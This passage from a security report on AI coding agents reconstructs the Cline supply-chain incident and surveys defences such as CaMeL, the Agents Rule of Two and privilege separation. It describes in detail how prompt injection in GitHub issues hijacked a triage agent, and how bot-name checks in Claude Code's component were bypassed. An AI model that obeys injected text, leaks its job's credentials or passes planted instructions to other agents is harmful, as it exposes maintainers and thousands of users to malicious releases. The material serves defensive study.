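*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a somewhat larger gap in open-source AI projects, where the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other pull requests. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest.

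Maintainers seem more cautious when a change concerns security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that they took longer to review agents' pull requests when these concerned security, and merged them less often. But according to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses in the patches they merged, while they rejected other patches over minor issues. A hijacker can also avoid the extra attention by making the change look unrelated to security, as the request for "diagnostic telemetry" did.

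No published experiment appears to have measured how often people catch malicious code from a hijacked agent. A bystander recognised the malware in Mythos 5's pull request, but that request came from a stranger, and maintainers may be less suspicious of pull requests from their own bot.

### A second AI reviewer

AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people miss or have no time to look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its five most important comments, although reviewers did much worse on one company's private code. Those bugs were accidental, but *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the bugs that AI attackers had planted.

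A project with little human review would gain a lot from a filter that good, but the filter isn't equivalent to a second person. Two-person review relies on the reviewer judging the change independently, and an AI reviewer often reads the same issue, code comments and pull request description as the agent that wrote the change. If a stranger's comment convinced one agent that an unfamiliar server was a faster relay, it may convince the other too. A hijacked agent may also write the description itself, and Yang, He and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or comments. The same text can therefore mislead both agents without any communication between them, whereas two employees would have to conspire to get a bad change through.

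Models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Two copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for two reviewers.

Having a different model do one of the reviews helps, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the difference itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, which may have been the better reviewer. Song excluded some unreliable records, and none of the errors came from an attacker.

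Two reviewers' misses on planted bugs are also far from independent. In the CyberDual tests, a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the bugs that a Claude reviewer had missed. At that rate, if the first reviewer misses 15% of the bugs, both miss about 5%. That is nearly four times the 1.4% expected if the second reviewer independently missed 9%.

A team can make the second check more independent by giving it different information. A reviewer that receives the code without the issue or the description has fewer claims to trust, though an attacker may still influence comments in the code. A simple program can also do part of the check without a model. One that listed every new network address in a change would have flagged the server in Dana's case, however persuasive the stranger's comment was.

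AI reviews don't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious problems. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but not more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. A reviewer looking for sabotage may therefore do better to read the change before the AI's review.

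### Judgment that was never written down

Before organisations used agents, written controls were only part of what protected them. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that much real-world authorisation existed only in the discretion of the people who handled requests. Its example is an attack on Instagram that came to light in June 2026. Attackers took over more than 20,000 accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add their email addresses to the accounts, then requesting password resets.

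According to Meta, the assistant worked as designed, but a separate check on whether the email address belonged to the account never ran. Stack Overflow argues that a human support worker could have noticed that a stranger was redirecting a celebrity's email and refused. When Meta gave that job to an agent, the system lost a safeguard that nobody had thought of as part of the software.

People fall for such stories too. In July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department and used the access they gained to take over prominent accounts, including Barack Obama's. Jia Tan persuaded an experienced maintainer to share control of XZ Utils. A fair test would compare the agent's error rate with that of actual staff, who are often tired and hurried, rather than with that of an ideal employee who is never fooled.

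People are harder to deceive in bulk than agents because they remember past tricks and warn one another. The attack on Instagram ran for about six weeks, and it is hard to imagine a human team granting the same odd request 20,000 times without anyone raising a concern.

Stack Overflow recommends putting the lost judgment into code. Before the assistant adds an email address, software outside the model should confirm that the requester has logged in as the account's owner. That would have stopped the Instagram attack, because the software has a clear fact to check. A coding agent's maintainers often have no such fact, because a program can establish who filed a bug report but generally not whether the bug is real or the suggested repair is wise.

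Some decisions therefore still need a person. Stack Overflow suggests human approval or a fixed rule for irreversible actions such as payments, deletions and permission changes. For a coding agent, the list would probably include publishing a release, adding a dependency and editing a CI workflow. The list has to be short, because an overworked reviewer has little time to notice anything odd.

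## Which account-compromise controls work on agents, tested on the Cline incident

Controls against account compromise try to distinguish an account's rightful user from an intruder. A hijacked agent is the rightful user of its account, so many of these controls have nothing to detect. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attack probably began with a hijacked agent and ended with a stolen token. Some of the controls would not have helped early in the attack but would have stopped it later.

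### What each control checks

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code or a passkey, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. A passkey is stronger than a code because it works only on the site it belongs to, whereas a fake login page can trick someone into typing a code. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) told npm publishers to use passkeys for any new second factor.

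An automated publishing job has nobody present to confirm a login, so services let programs present tokens instead. npm's granular tokens, which a maintainer can limit to certain packages, don't require a second factor, according to GitHub's *Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens* (2022). Someone who steals one can use it without logging in.

Device and location checks compare a request with the machines and places an account normally uses. A maintainer can restrict an npm token to a range of network addresses (GitHub, *General availability of granular access token on npm*, 2023), which would stop a thief from using it from outside that range. The restriction is less precise for a project that runs its jobs on a code host's shared machines, because other people's jobs use the same addresses.

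Secret scanning searches code, comments and logs for text that looks like a credential, so the owner can revoke it. If a hijacked agent pastes a token into a public comment, a scanner may well find it. But the attacker may copy the token first, and a scanner won't detect a token that the agent sends directly to the attacker's server.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a team replaces a token every 90 days and a thief takes it at a random moment, the thief has 45 days on average to use it. With a token that lasts six hours, the average is three hours.

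Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, and revocation means making the service refuse the old one. A team that creates a new token but forgets to revoke the old one has two working tokens, and a thief may have the old one.

### The right agent with the right token

Suppose a service decides whether to accept a request by looking at the token, the machine, the time of day and the permissions attached to the account. A stranger's comment can change what an agent asks for without changing any of these. If the details that a check looks at are distributed the same way in hijacked and normal sessions, then for any rule based on those details:

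- P(alarm, given a hijacked session) = P(alarm, given a normal session)

If a hijack changes nothing that a rule checks, making the rule stricter doesn't help. A rule that stops 30% of hijacked sessions will also stop 30% of honest ones, which is no better than stopping sessions at random. The rates can differ if, for example, the attacker takes the token and uses it on another machine. That is credential theft, so the controls against it begin to work.

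Rotating credentials has a similar limit. In the invented case, Dana's team could replace every credential the agent had touched, locking out anyone who had copied one. But the agent would get a new token for its next task, and the same comment could mislead it again. GitHub's job tokens already change with every job, so rotating them more often would not help against a hijack.

A team should still rotate credentials after a hijack, since the agent may have leaked them.

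### Cline's triage agent

Cline works in code editors and from the command line, and had more than five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a CI workflow that used Anthropic's Claude Code component to respond to new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

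The agent itself had few permissions. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change code. The job also had access to an Anthropic API key, which was worth stealing, but not to a token for publishing Cline.

However, the triage job shared a build cache with a release job that did have publishing tokens. A build cache stores files that one job has downloaded or prepared so that later jobs can reuse them. On GitHub, workflows running on a repository's main branch share a cache, even if some of them never use it. Every night, the release job took some of Cline's software dependencies from this cache and published a test version. Anyone who controlled the triage job could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them, and use them to read its tokens.

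These tokens could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly test versions. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to a particular product. On npm, the nightly and ordinary versions of the command-line program were the same package. Cline's production release workflow needed a maintainer's approval to run, but someone with a stolen token could skip the workflow and publish directly to npm.

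Khan, a security researcher, found the problem in late December and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He sent two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number that looked automated. He had tested the attack on his own copy of the repository, where the agent ran his commands in every attempt.

Khan's copy was public, so other people could see his test issues. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and found that somebody had apparently copied them. On 28 January, an account called glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", forked Cline. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue on the real repository, whose title closely followed Khan's test. About five minutes after that, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

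Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed when a clean-up step stopped without printing anything. Khan recognised this as a typical sign of a cache-tampering tool he had written and published.

Khan publicly disclosed the vulnerability on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflow and began replacing their tokens. They also stopped the publishing jobs from using the cache. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February.

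The exposed npm token still worked because someone had deleted the wrong one. The maintainers had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used the token to publish cline@2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous version, but the installer now also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the maintainers published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30. They also revoked the right token. The bad version had been available for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts its downloads at roughly 4,000.

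Analysts disagree about how dangerous the OpenClaw installation was. Likhith calls OpenClaw unusually valuable for an attacker to install because it has broad access to the machine and can keep running in the background after a restart. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, thinks the episode was closer to a prank and points out that the installer never started OpenClaw's background service. Plate's reading fits the facts better, though the same token would have let the intruder publish real malware.

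### How much of the chain is proved

Much of the incident is well documented. Cline has confirmed how the workflow was set up and which token the intruder used. The archive contains the issue from 28 January, and the release job records include the odd failures.

The connection between these facts is an inference. None of the published accounts includes a log of Cline's agent obeying the issue. The issue directed the agent to software in the attacker's fork. That software would have fetched another script, but someone had deleted the script by the time Bargury looked for it. The script may have tampered with the cache, or it may only have been a test of whether the agent would run it.

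Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the triage workflow, although he considered this the most obvious path. Bargury later found that someone had tried the injection on Cline's own repository three days before the first strange failure, and that the same account had opened more test issues until the day the failures began. This makes the triage workflow a more likely entry point.

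For the triage agent to have been the entry point, three things still have to be true: the agent obeyed the attacker's instructions, its job altered the cache, and the altered cache gave the attacker the token. Assuming, for illustration, that each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. The triage agent is therefore the most likely entry point, but nobody has proved it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the same chain as established, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies it with "reportedly".

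It is even less certain who published the bad version. Bargury says with high confidence that the owner of glthub-actions stole the token and used it in February. He suspects a bug hunter, partly because the account had also probed a test repository of the software company New Relic a day earlier and the payload was harmless. But the account no longer exists, its owner is unknown, and whoever stole the token could have given it to someone else. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or what they wanted.

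### Where the hijack became a theft

If the attack did start with the triage agent, it began as a hijack and then changed form twice. First, the nightly release job loaded and ran altered files, which was ordinary build tampering because that job didn't use a language model. Then, once the npm token left the release job, the attacker had a stolen credential and no longer needed the agent.

The maintainers removed the agent on 9 February, eight days before the bad release. That closed the original entry point but left an already stolen token valid. If they had revoked the token and kept the agent, that release would have failed, but another stranger could have started a new attack by opening an issue.

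| Step in the likely attack | Control that would have acted | What happened at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Let only people with write access start it | The maintainers had opened it to everyone |
| The agent runs the stranger's commands | Give a triage agent no shell access | The agent could run any command |
| Altered files enter the shared cache | Keep the cache out of jobs that hold publishing tokens | Cline did this on 9 February |
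| The release job reveals its tokens | Store no long-lived token there; use a separate package and token for nightly versions | One npm token covered both kinds of release |
| The intruder keeps the npm token | Expiry within days; revocation, tested on the token itself | The token stayed live after Cline thought it had revoked it |
| The intruder publishes version 2.3.0 | Have npm refuse tokens for this package; limit the token to known addresses | npm accepted the token |
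| Users install the new version | Wait a day or two before installing new releases; check where they came from | About 4,000 downloads |

None of the login controls applies before the intruder steals the token. GitHub received an issue from a valid account, started a job the maintainers had configured, and gave the job a valid token. A second factor for Cline's maintainers would not have helped, because nobody logged in as one of them. Code review would not have caught the bad release either, because the intruder never proposed a change to the repository.

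A short enough expiry would probably have worked. The token most likely leaked between 28 January, when the injection appeared, and 9 February, when Cline stopped its release jobs from using the cache. The intruder therefore probably held it for eight to 20 days before publishing. A one-week token would have expired by then, but a 90-day token might well still have been valid.

The clearest lesson of the case comes from Cline's failed revocation, which had nothing to do with language models. The maintainers checked an incomplete list of tokens. A safer test is to try the old token and confirm that npm rejects it. They had a second chance to catch the mistake when the anonymous email arrived, because its sender had said which credentials still worked. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated his warnings more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

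Fast detection had limited effect. StepSecurity, the company Likhith works for, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release stayed up for nearly eight hours. If people downloaded it at a steady rate, only about 120 of the 4,000 downloads came before the alert. StepSecurity sells a tool that makes projects wait two days before they adopt a new package version. Such a delay would have protected anyone who used it, but it works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime.

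### Publishing without a stored token

A project can avoid keeping a publishing token that a thief could steal. npm's version of this is called trusted publishing, and it uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service prove to another who is making a request. It works as follows:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that describes the job.
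3. npm checks the signature and compares the statement with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm accepts the new version, and the credential soon expires.

Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes a shift to programs proving their identity when they need to, instead of storing credentials. npm also attaches a provenance record that links the package to its source repository and the job that built it.

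According to the official advisory, Cline "now uses" trusted publishing for its npm releases, and Snyk describes the switch as a response to the incident. npm's records suggest that Cline switched earlier. Plate found a nightly version of Cline that had gone through trusted publishing on the day of the attack. If the number in its name is a timestamp, as it appears to be, the nightly came out about 50 minutes after the bad release and seven hours before the clean one. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had also used trusted publishing. But Cline told Khan on 11 February that its organisation's accounts had published every npm version, which is hard to reconcile with Likhith's report, so the date of the switch remains uncertain.

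Trusted publishing was running by 17 February but did not stop the intruder, because turning it on does not disable existing tokens and npm still accepted the old one. A separate npm setting requires a second factor for people and refuses all tokens, while still allowing trusted publishing. With that setting on, the intruder could not have published using the token that Cline failed to revoke. *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them*, a guide from the blockchain organisation Optimism, recommends this setup and estimates that the move takes about half an hour per package.

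Until September 2026, some projects had a good reason to keep a token. npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package, which was awkward for teams with separate workflows for stable and test versions. GitHub then removed that limit (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). npm now accepts a release that matches any one of a package's configurations, so a carelessly written one weakens the package's security, however strict the others are.

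### When the release job itself is compromised

GitHub overstated the security of npm trusted publishing when it said in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Linsley (2026) reports in *Postmortem* that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes without stealing any npm token. The attacker got into the CI system through a badly configured workflow, tampered with the build cache, and took the job's short-lived identity token from the memory of the machine running it.

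The middle of that attack closely resembles the likely one on Cline. If Cline had kept no npm token, an intruder who controlled its nightly job through the cache could probably still have published a bad version from inside that job. But they would have had to do so while the tampering still worked, because they would have had no saved credential to use two weeks later, after the maintainers had cleaned up.

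A bad release made this way would also be harder to spot. Version 2.3.0 stood out because it came from an ordinary user account and had no provenance record. A release from the project's own compromised job would presumably carry a valid record naming the right repository and workflow. Like the signature on a hijacked agent's commit, the record would be accurate but wouldn't show who had caused the release.

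By default, npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains. A worm (malware that spreads by itself) exploited this gap by using stolen GitHub credentials to work from its own branch instead of the protected main branch. In principle, a hijacked agent could do the same if it can push to a branch and edit the release workflow there. Maintainers can prevent this by also tying the publishing identity to a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can restrict a job to certain branches or require a person's approval.

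All of these problems occur because any program inside a job can generally use the job's identity, which makes that identity a form of ambient authority. Checking the identity establishes which job made a request, so a confused deputy running in that job passes the check. A team should therefore run its agents in jobs that have no publishing identity and share nothing with the jobs that do.

### Who may start the agent

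One account control does act before a hijack. Before running an agent, the system can check whether the person who triggered it has permission to change the repository. The compiler in Hardy's story lacked a similar check.

Anthropic's Claude Code component for GitHub makes this check by default. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, published on 1 June, RyotaK (2026) found that anyone could get past it because the code accepted any account whose name ended in the suffix GitHub gives to bots, without checking the bot's permissions. The programmers had apparently assumed that a repository's administrators had installed any bot active in it.

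That assumption was wrong. Anyone can register an application with GitHub and install it on their own repository. The application gets a bot's name and can open issues on any public repository. One of the component's two modes also checked that a human had started the agent, but the other did not. In that other mode, an outsider could therefore start a project's agent and supply the text it read, even if the maintainers had kept the safe default.

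A hijacked agent could reveal the credentials that its job used to request a short-lived identity token. The attacker could then request that token and exchange it for a GitHub token with permission to change the project's code. Anthropic used the component in its own repositories, including the one that held the component's source code. RyotaK concluded that an attacker could therefore have altered the component and reached every project that used it.

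RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing bots by default. Anthropic rated his findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him $4,800. Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, and acted only after he had published it.

A second problem was that the component has an option to let people without write access start the agent. Anthropic's documentation called this option risky, but RyotaK found it switched on in Anthropic's triage workflow and in an example that Anthropic published for others to copy. Cline's workflow used it too. Many maintainers will have copied the weakness from Anthropic's example.

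The check also has to apply to the text the agent reads. If a trusted maintainer opens an issue and triggers the agent, an attacker could edit the issue before the agent fetches it. The check would approve the maintainer, but the agent would read the attacker's text. An outsider can't normally edit a maintainer's issue, but RyotaK showed that a hijacked triage agent could leak a token that allowed such edits. Anthropic responded by making the component ignore issues and comments edited after the agent was triggered.

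Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a related flaw in a newer version of the component. The permission check and the filter for late comments referred to different events, so someone with only a triage role, which lets a person manage issues but not change code, could get text into a job that a more trusted person had authorised.

These are ordinary programming errors with ordinary fixes, but they are easy to make, and each is damaging when the agent has broad access. In June Microsoft described another flaw in the same component. An attacker who had already influenced the agent might use the flaw to steer its file-reading tool toward sensitive files on the CI machine. By then RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He advises against opening the agent to strangers, even in a job with few permissions.

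## Limiting what an agent may do after reading outsiders' text

A maintainer can still merge code after reading a stranger's bug report, because a person can usually read a request without obeying it. A coding agent does this less reliably, so several newer controls limit what it may do depending on whose text it has read.

Three common jobs illustrate the drawbacks of these controls. One agent labels new issues, another fixes a bug that an outsider reported, and a third updates a dependency and adapts the project's code to the new version.

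### Dropping to the outsider's permissions

The simplest control is the privilege-drop rule that David C cites, under which a model has no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is processing. His example is an assistant that handles email from random people. They can't use the company's privileged tools, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads their messages.

An issue often contains text by several people. A strict version of the rule would leave the agent only the permissions that all of them share. If A is the agent's own set of permissions and P(x) is the set belonging to the author of text x, then after the agent has read texts x₁ to xₙ:

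- permitted actions = A ∩ P(x₁) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ)

On a public GitHub project, anyone can read the code and comment on an issue, but only people with a role in the project can label other people's issues. The rule therefore forbids the triage agent's main task. The agent could suggest a label in a comment for a maintainer to apply, but that would save little work. Many teams would reasonably make an exception for labeling, because a wrong label does little harm and is easy to correct.

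These limits interfere less with bug fixing, because the agent can still propose a patch from a fork, as any stranger can. It can't push to the project's own branches, read private data, or run jobs that have access to secrets.

For a dependency update, the outsiders are the package's developers, who wrote the release notes and documentation. They normally have no permissions in the project, so an agent that has read their text can only propose an update from a fork. Ordinary software can change a version number without reading any prose, so the rule doesn't hinder simple updates. It mainly affects updates where the agent has to read the documentation to find out what changed. The rule also leaves much of the risk in place, because the developers' code will run inside the project and an attacker who controls the package doesn't need to hijack the agent.

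An agent may read a password before it reads a stranger's issue. Removing its access to the password file at that point doesn't remove the password from the text it is working with, and it can still reveal the password in a comment, which any stranger can post. The team has to start a new session before the agent reads the issue, or make sure the agent never sees the password.

### The Agents Rule of Two

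Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at combinations of powers within one session. An agent should have no more than two of these:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the team must validate them in another reliable way. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

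| Task | What the privilege-drop rule forbids | One way to satisfy the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of new issues | Applying labels or closing other people's issues | Let the agent read strangers' issues and apply labels, but give it no secrets or private repositories |
| Repair of a bug an outsider reported | Pushing to the project's branches; using secrets or private data | Let it edit a disposable copy of public code, and have a person approve whatever leaves that copy |
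| Dependency update | The same, once the agent has read the package's documentation | Let it download and test the package in a job without secrets, and have a person merge the result |

The Rule of Two is less restrictive and lets the triage agent do its work, but a team applying it has to recognise everything that counts as sensitive. Cline's triage agent seemed to have only A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally). However, its job shared a cache with the release job, so it also had B (access to sensitive systems or data).

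It also makes sense to treat a public project's main branch as a sensitive system. The code contains no secrets, but a malicious change to that branch can reach every user, so write access to it should count as more than C.

A team can also keep B and C and remove A. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that works on production systems and sees only data from authors the company trusts. Such an agent couldn't read a stranger's bug report, and could read a package's documentation only if somebody had approved it.

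Meta allows some changes to an agent's capabilities within a session. An agent might research a new package online, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private code. Injected text would remain in its context and could influence the code it wrote, so someone would have to check that code before it left the session. Meta acknowledges that a person may approve a warning without reading it, and that some background jobs won't fit the rule.

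### CaMeL: a plan made before the reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

1. A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
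3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

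CaMeL calls these tags capabilities and defines them, as quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), as tags "assigned to each individual value". A capability in Hardy's sense grants access to a resource, whereas CaMeL's tags describe a piece of data and the policy determines what may happen to it.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample plan that reads the messages in a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a note to that address. A hostile message can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that deletes files. The address is also tagged as coming from untrusted text, so a policy can block anything sent to it.

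Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee in two parts. One is control-flow integrity:

- plan = program written from the trusted request and trusted descriptions of the tools
- every sequence of tool calls in a run is a path through that plan

Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create a new one. The policy also applies to every tool call, but this protection is only as strong as the policy somebody writes. If the policy is empty, the only protection left is that untrusted text can't add branches to the plan.

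The guarantee suits triage well. The plan can be to read an issue, have the quarantined model choose one of five labels, and apply that label, so the worst a stranger can cause is a wrong label. The guarantee is a poor fit for bug fixing, because the privileged model has to plan the repair before it has any information about what the report contains, which file is at fault or how the tests fail.

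In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL halved the share of tasks an agent completed. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks and attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. With CaMeL, it completed 30.9% and no attack succeeded. Hu and colleagues had cut the number of times the privileged model could retry from ten to three, and they put the completion rate in CaMeL's original paper at about 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a CaMeL-based design with five models and found that it tended to reduce task completion less as models became more capable.

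### What CaMeL leaves out

CaMeL trusts the user's request, which is reasonable when a maintainer types it. But a maintainer may paste in a paragraph from a stranger's issue, and the privileged model will then treat that paragraph as an instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists this among CaMeL's limits, along with the expense of running two models and the lack of protection against side channels. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes.

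The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, as coding agents increasingly do. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent didn't obey it, but passed it on in the summary it gave to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. CaMeL didn't prevent this because each agent had followed a plan made from input it treated as trusted.

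Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. Attacks on their multi-agent benchmark succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that this weakness seldom mattered in the benchmark's ready-made attacks, though an attacker who knew about it could target it. They didn't test multi-CaMeL on coding.

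CaMeLoT addresses a smaller problem with CaMeL, which checks its policies one tool call at a time, so a plan can run for an hour before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a policy requires approval before an action and the plan has no approval step, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and returns it to the privileged model for repair. A software team could use such a check to require approval before every release.

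### Patterns that suit code work

CaMeL is one of several ways to apply a principle that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns and doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of model.

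The action-selector pattern is useful for triage. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The map-reduce pattern suits the search for duplicates. A separate model with no tools reads each old issue and answers only whether it matches the new one, and ordinary software collects the answers. A hostile issue can make the answer about itself wrong but can't influence how the models read the others.

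Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a software engineering agent. One asks the developer to confirm sensitive actions, which is tiresome and easy to bypass, since a hijacked agent can put a dangerous request into the code instead of making it directly. Another restricts the agent to trusted documentation and code, which makes it much less useful. The safest uses a quarantined model to convert outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most, say, 30 characters, and the agent that writes code sees only this list. That could work when a dependency update renames functions, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on when a function's behaviour changes.

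### Designs tested on bug fixing

Researchers have since tested designs of this kind on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a patch works. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, a paper from 2025 revised in 2026, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues let a quarantined agent read the bug report but pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists, not free text.

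The quarantined agent picks a type of bug from the list and identifies suspicious code by file number and line number. A planning agent that hasn't seen the report uses a clean copy of the project to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report chooses one, but can return only the plan's number. Another agent then writes the patch from the chosen plan and the suspicious locations. The agents that write the plans and the patch therefore never see any sentence the outsider wrote.

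Hu and colleagues accept a weaker barrier so that their agents complete more repairs. One agent reads the report, watches a second agent work, and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. The second agent can run commands but can't read the report. The design relies on the observation that successful injections against the strongest models tend to be long. A separate detector also screens each hint.

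*Authority Is Not a String* presents another approach, CapScope, which fixes agents' permissions before they read hostile text. A model first predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software then freezes those permissions and gives each sub-agent some of them. The sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, so a hostile message in the test output can't make it plant a backdoor there.

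| Design | What outsiders' text can reach | Repairs completed, without and with the design | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation, tested by Hu and colleagues | Only an agent that can neither act nor report back | 61.2%, 0% | 97.0%, 0% |
| Type-directed separation | The acting agent, but only as numbers and fixed choices | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |
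| Twin Agent | The acting agent, but only as short hints | 61.2%, 62.5% | 97.0%, 0% |
| CapScope | Every agent, each with limited permissions | 96%, 91% | 63%, 4% |

The CapScope figures come from five small Python repairs with one inexpensive model, so they don't show that it beats the others. They are more useful for comparing setups within the experiment. When all the sub-agents shared one set of permissions tailored to the task, 44% of attacks still succeeded, so most of the protection came from dividing the permissions among the agents. Dividing them also slowed the agents down, with the average run taking 316 seconds, compared with 145 with no restrictions. All three successful attacks came through the project's instruction file for agents.

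Under complete separation, the agent learns nothing about the bug and can't fix it, so these designs have to let some information through. Type-directed separation recovers about two thirds of the repairs, with a strong guarantee against injected commands. Twin Agent recovers them all at about twice the running cost, but has no formal guarantee. When Hu and colleagues attacked it with knowledge of its design, 11 of 232 attempts (4.7%) succeeded. None of those 11 worked again in five further runs each, which suggests that luck played a part, but an attacker who can file more issues gets more chances to succeed.

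### GitHub's separate job for changes

GitHub uses some of these ideas in Agentic Workflows, which it introduced in 2026. A team describes a task in plain language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a CI workflow with explicit limits. GitHub says the agent reasons about the repository but has no authority to change it.

By default, a run goes through these stages:

1. A filter removes GitHub content from people the team hasn't chosen to trust.
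2. The agent runs in a container (an isolated environment) with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that limits which sites it can contact. It holds no secrets. Even the key for the language model stays in a separate container that forwards the agent's requests.
3. If the agent wants to post a comment or propose a change, it saves a request instead.
4. After the agent stops, other software checks the requests. The team decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, for instance no more than three pull requests. The software can also remove web addresses and secrets.
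5. A further job looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.
6. A separate job, with only the permissions it needs, applies the requests that remain.

GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that a pull request from a fork doesn't start a workflow unless the team allows it. That would have kept out the false instruction files that Isbarov and colleagues supplied through pull requests, if those requests came from forks.

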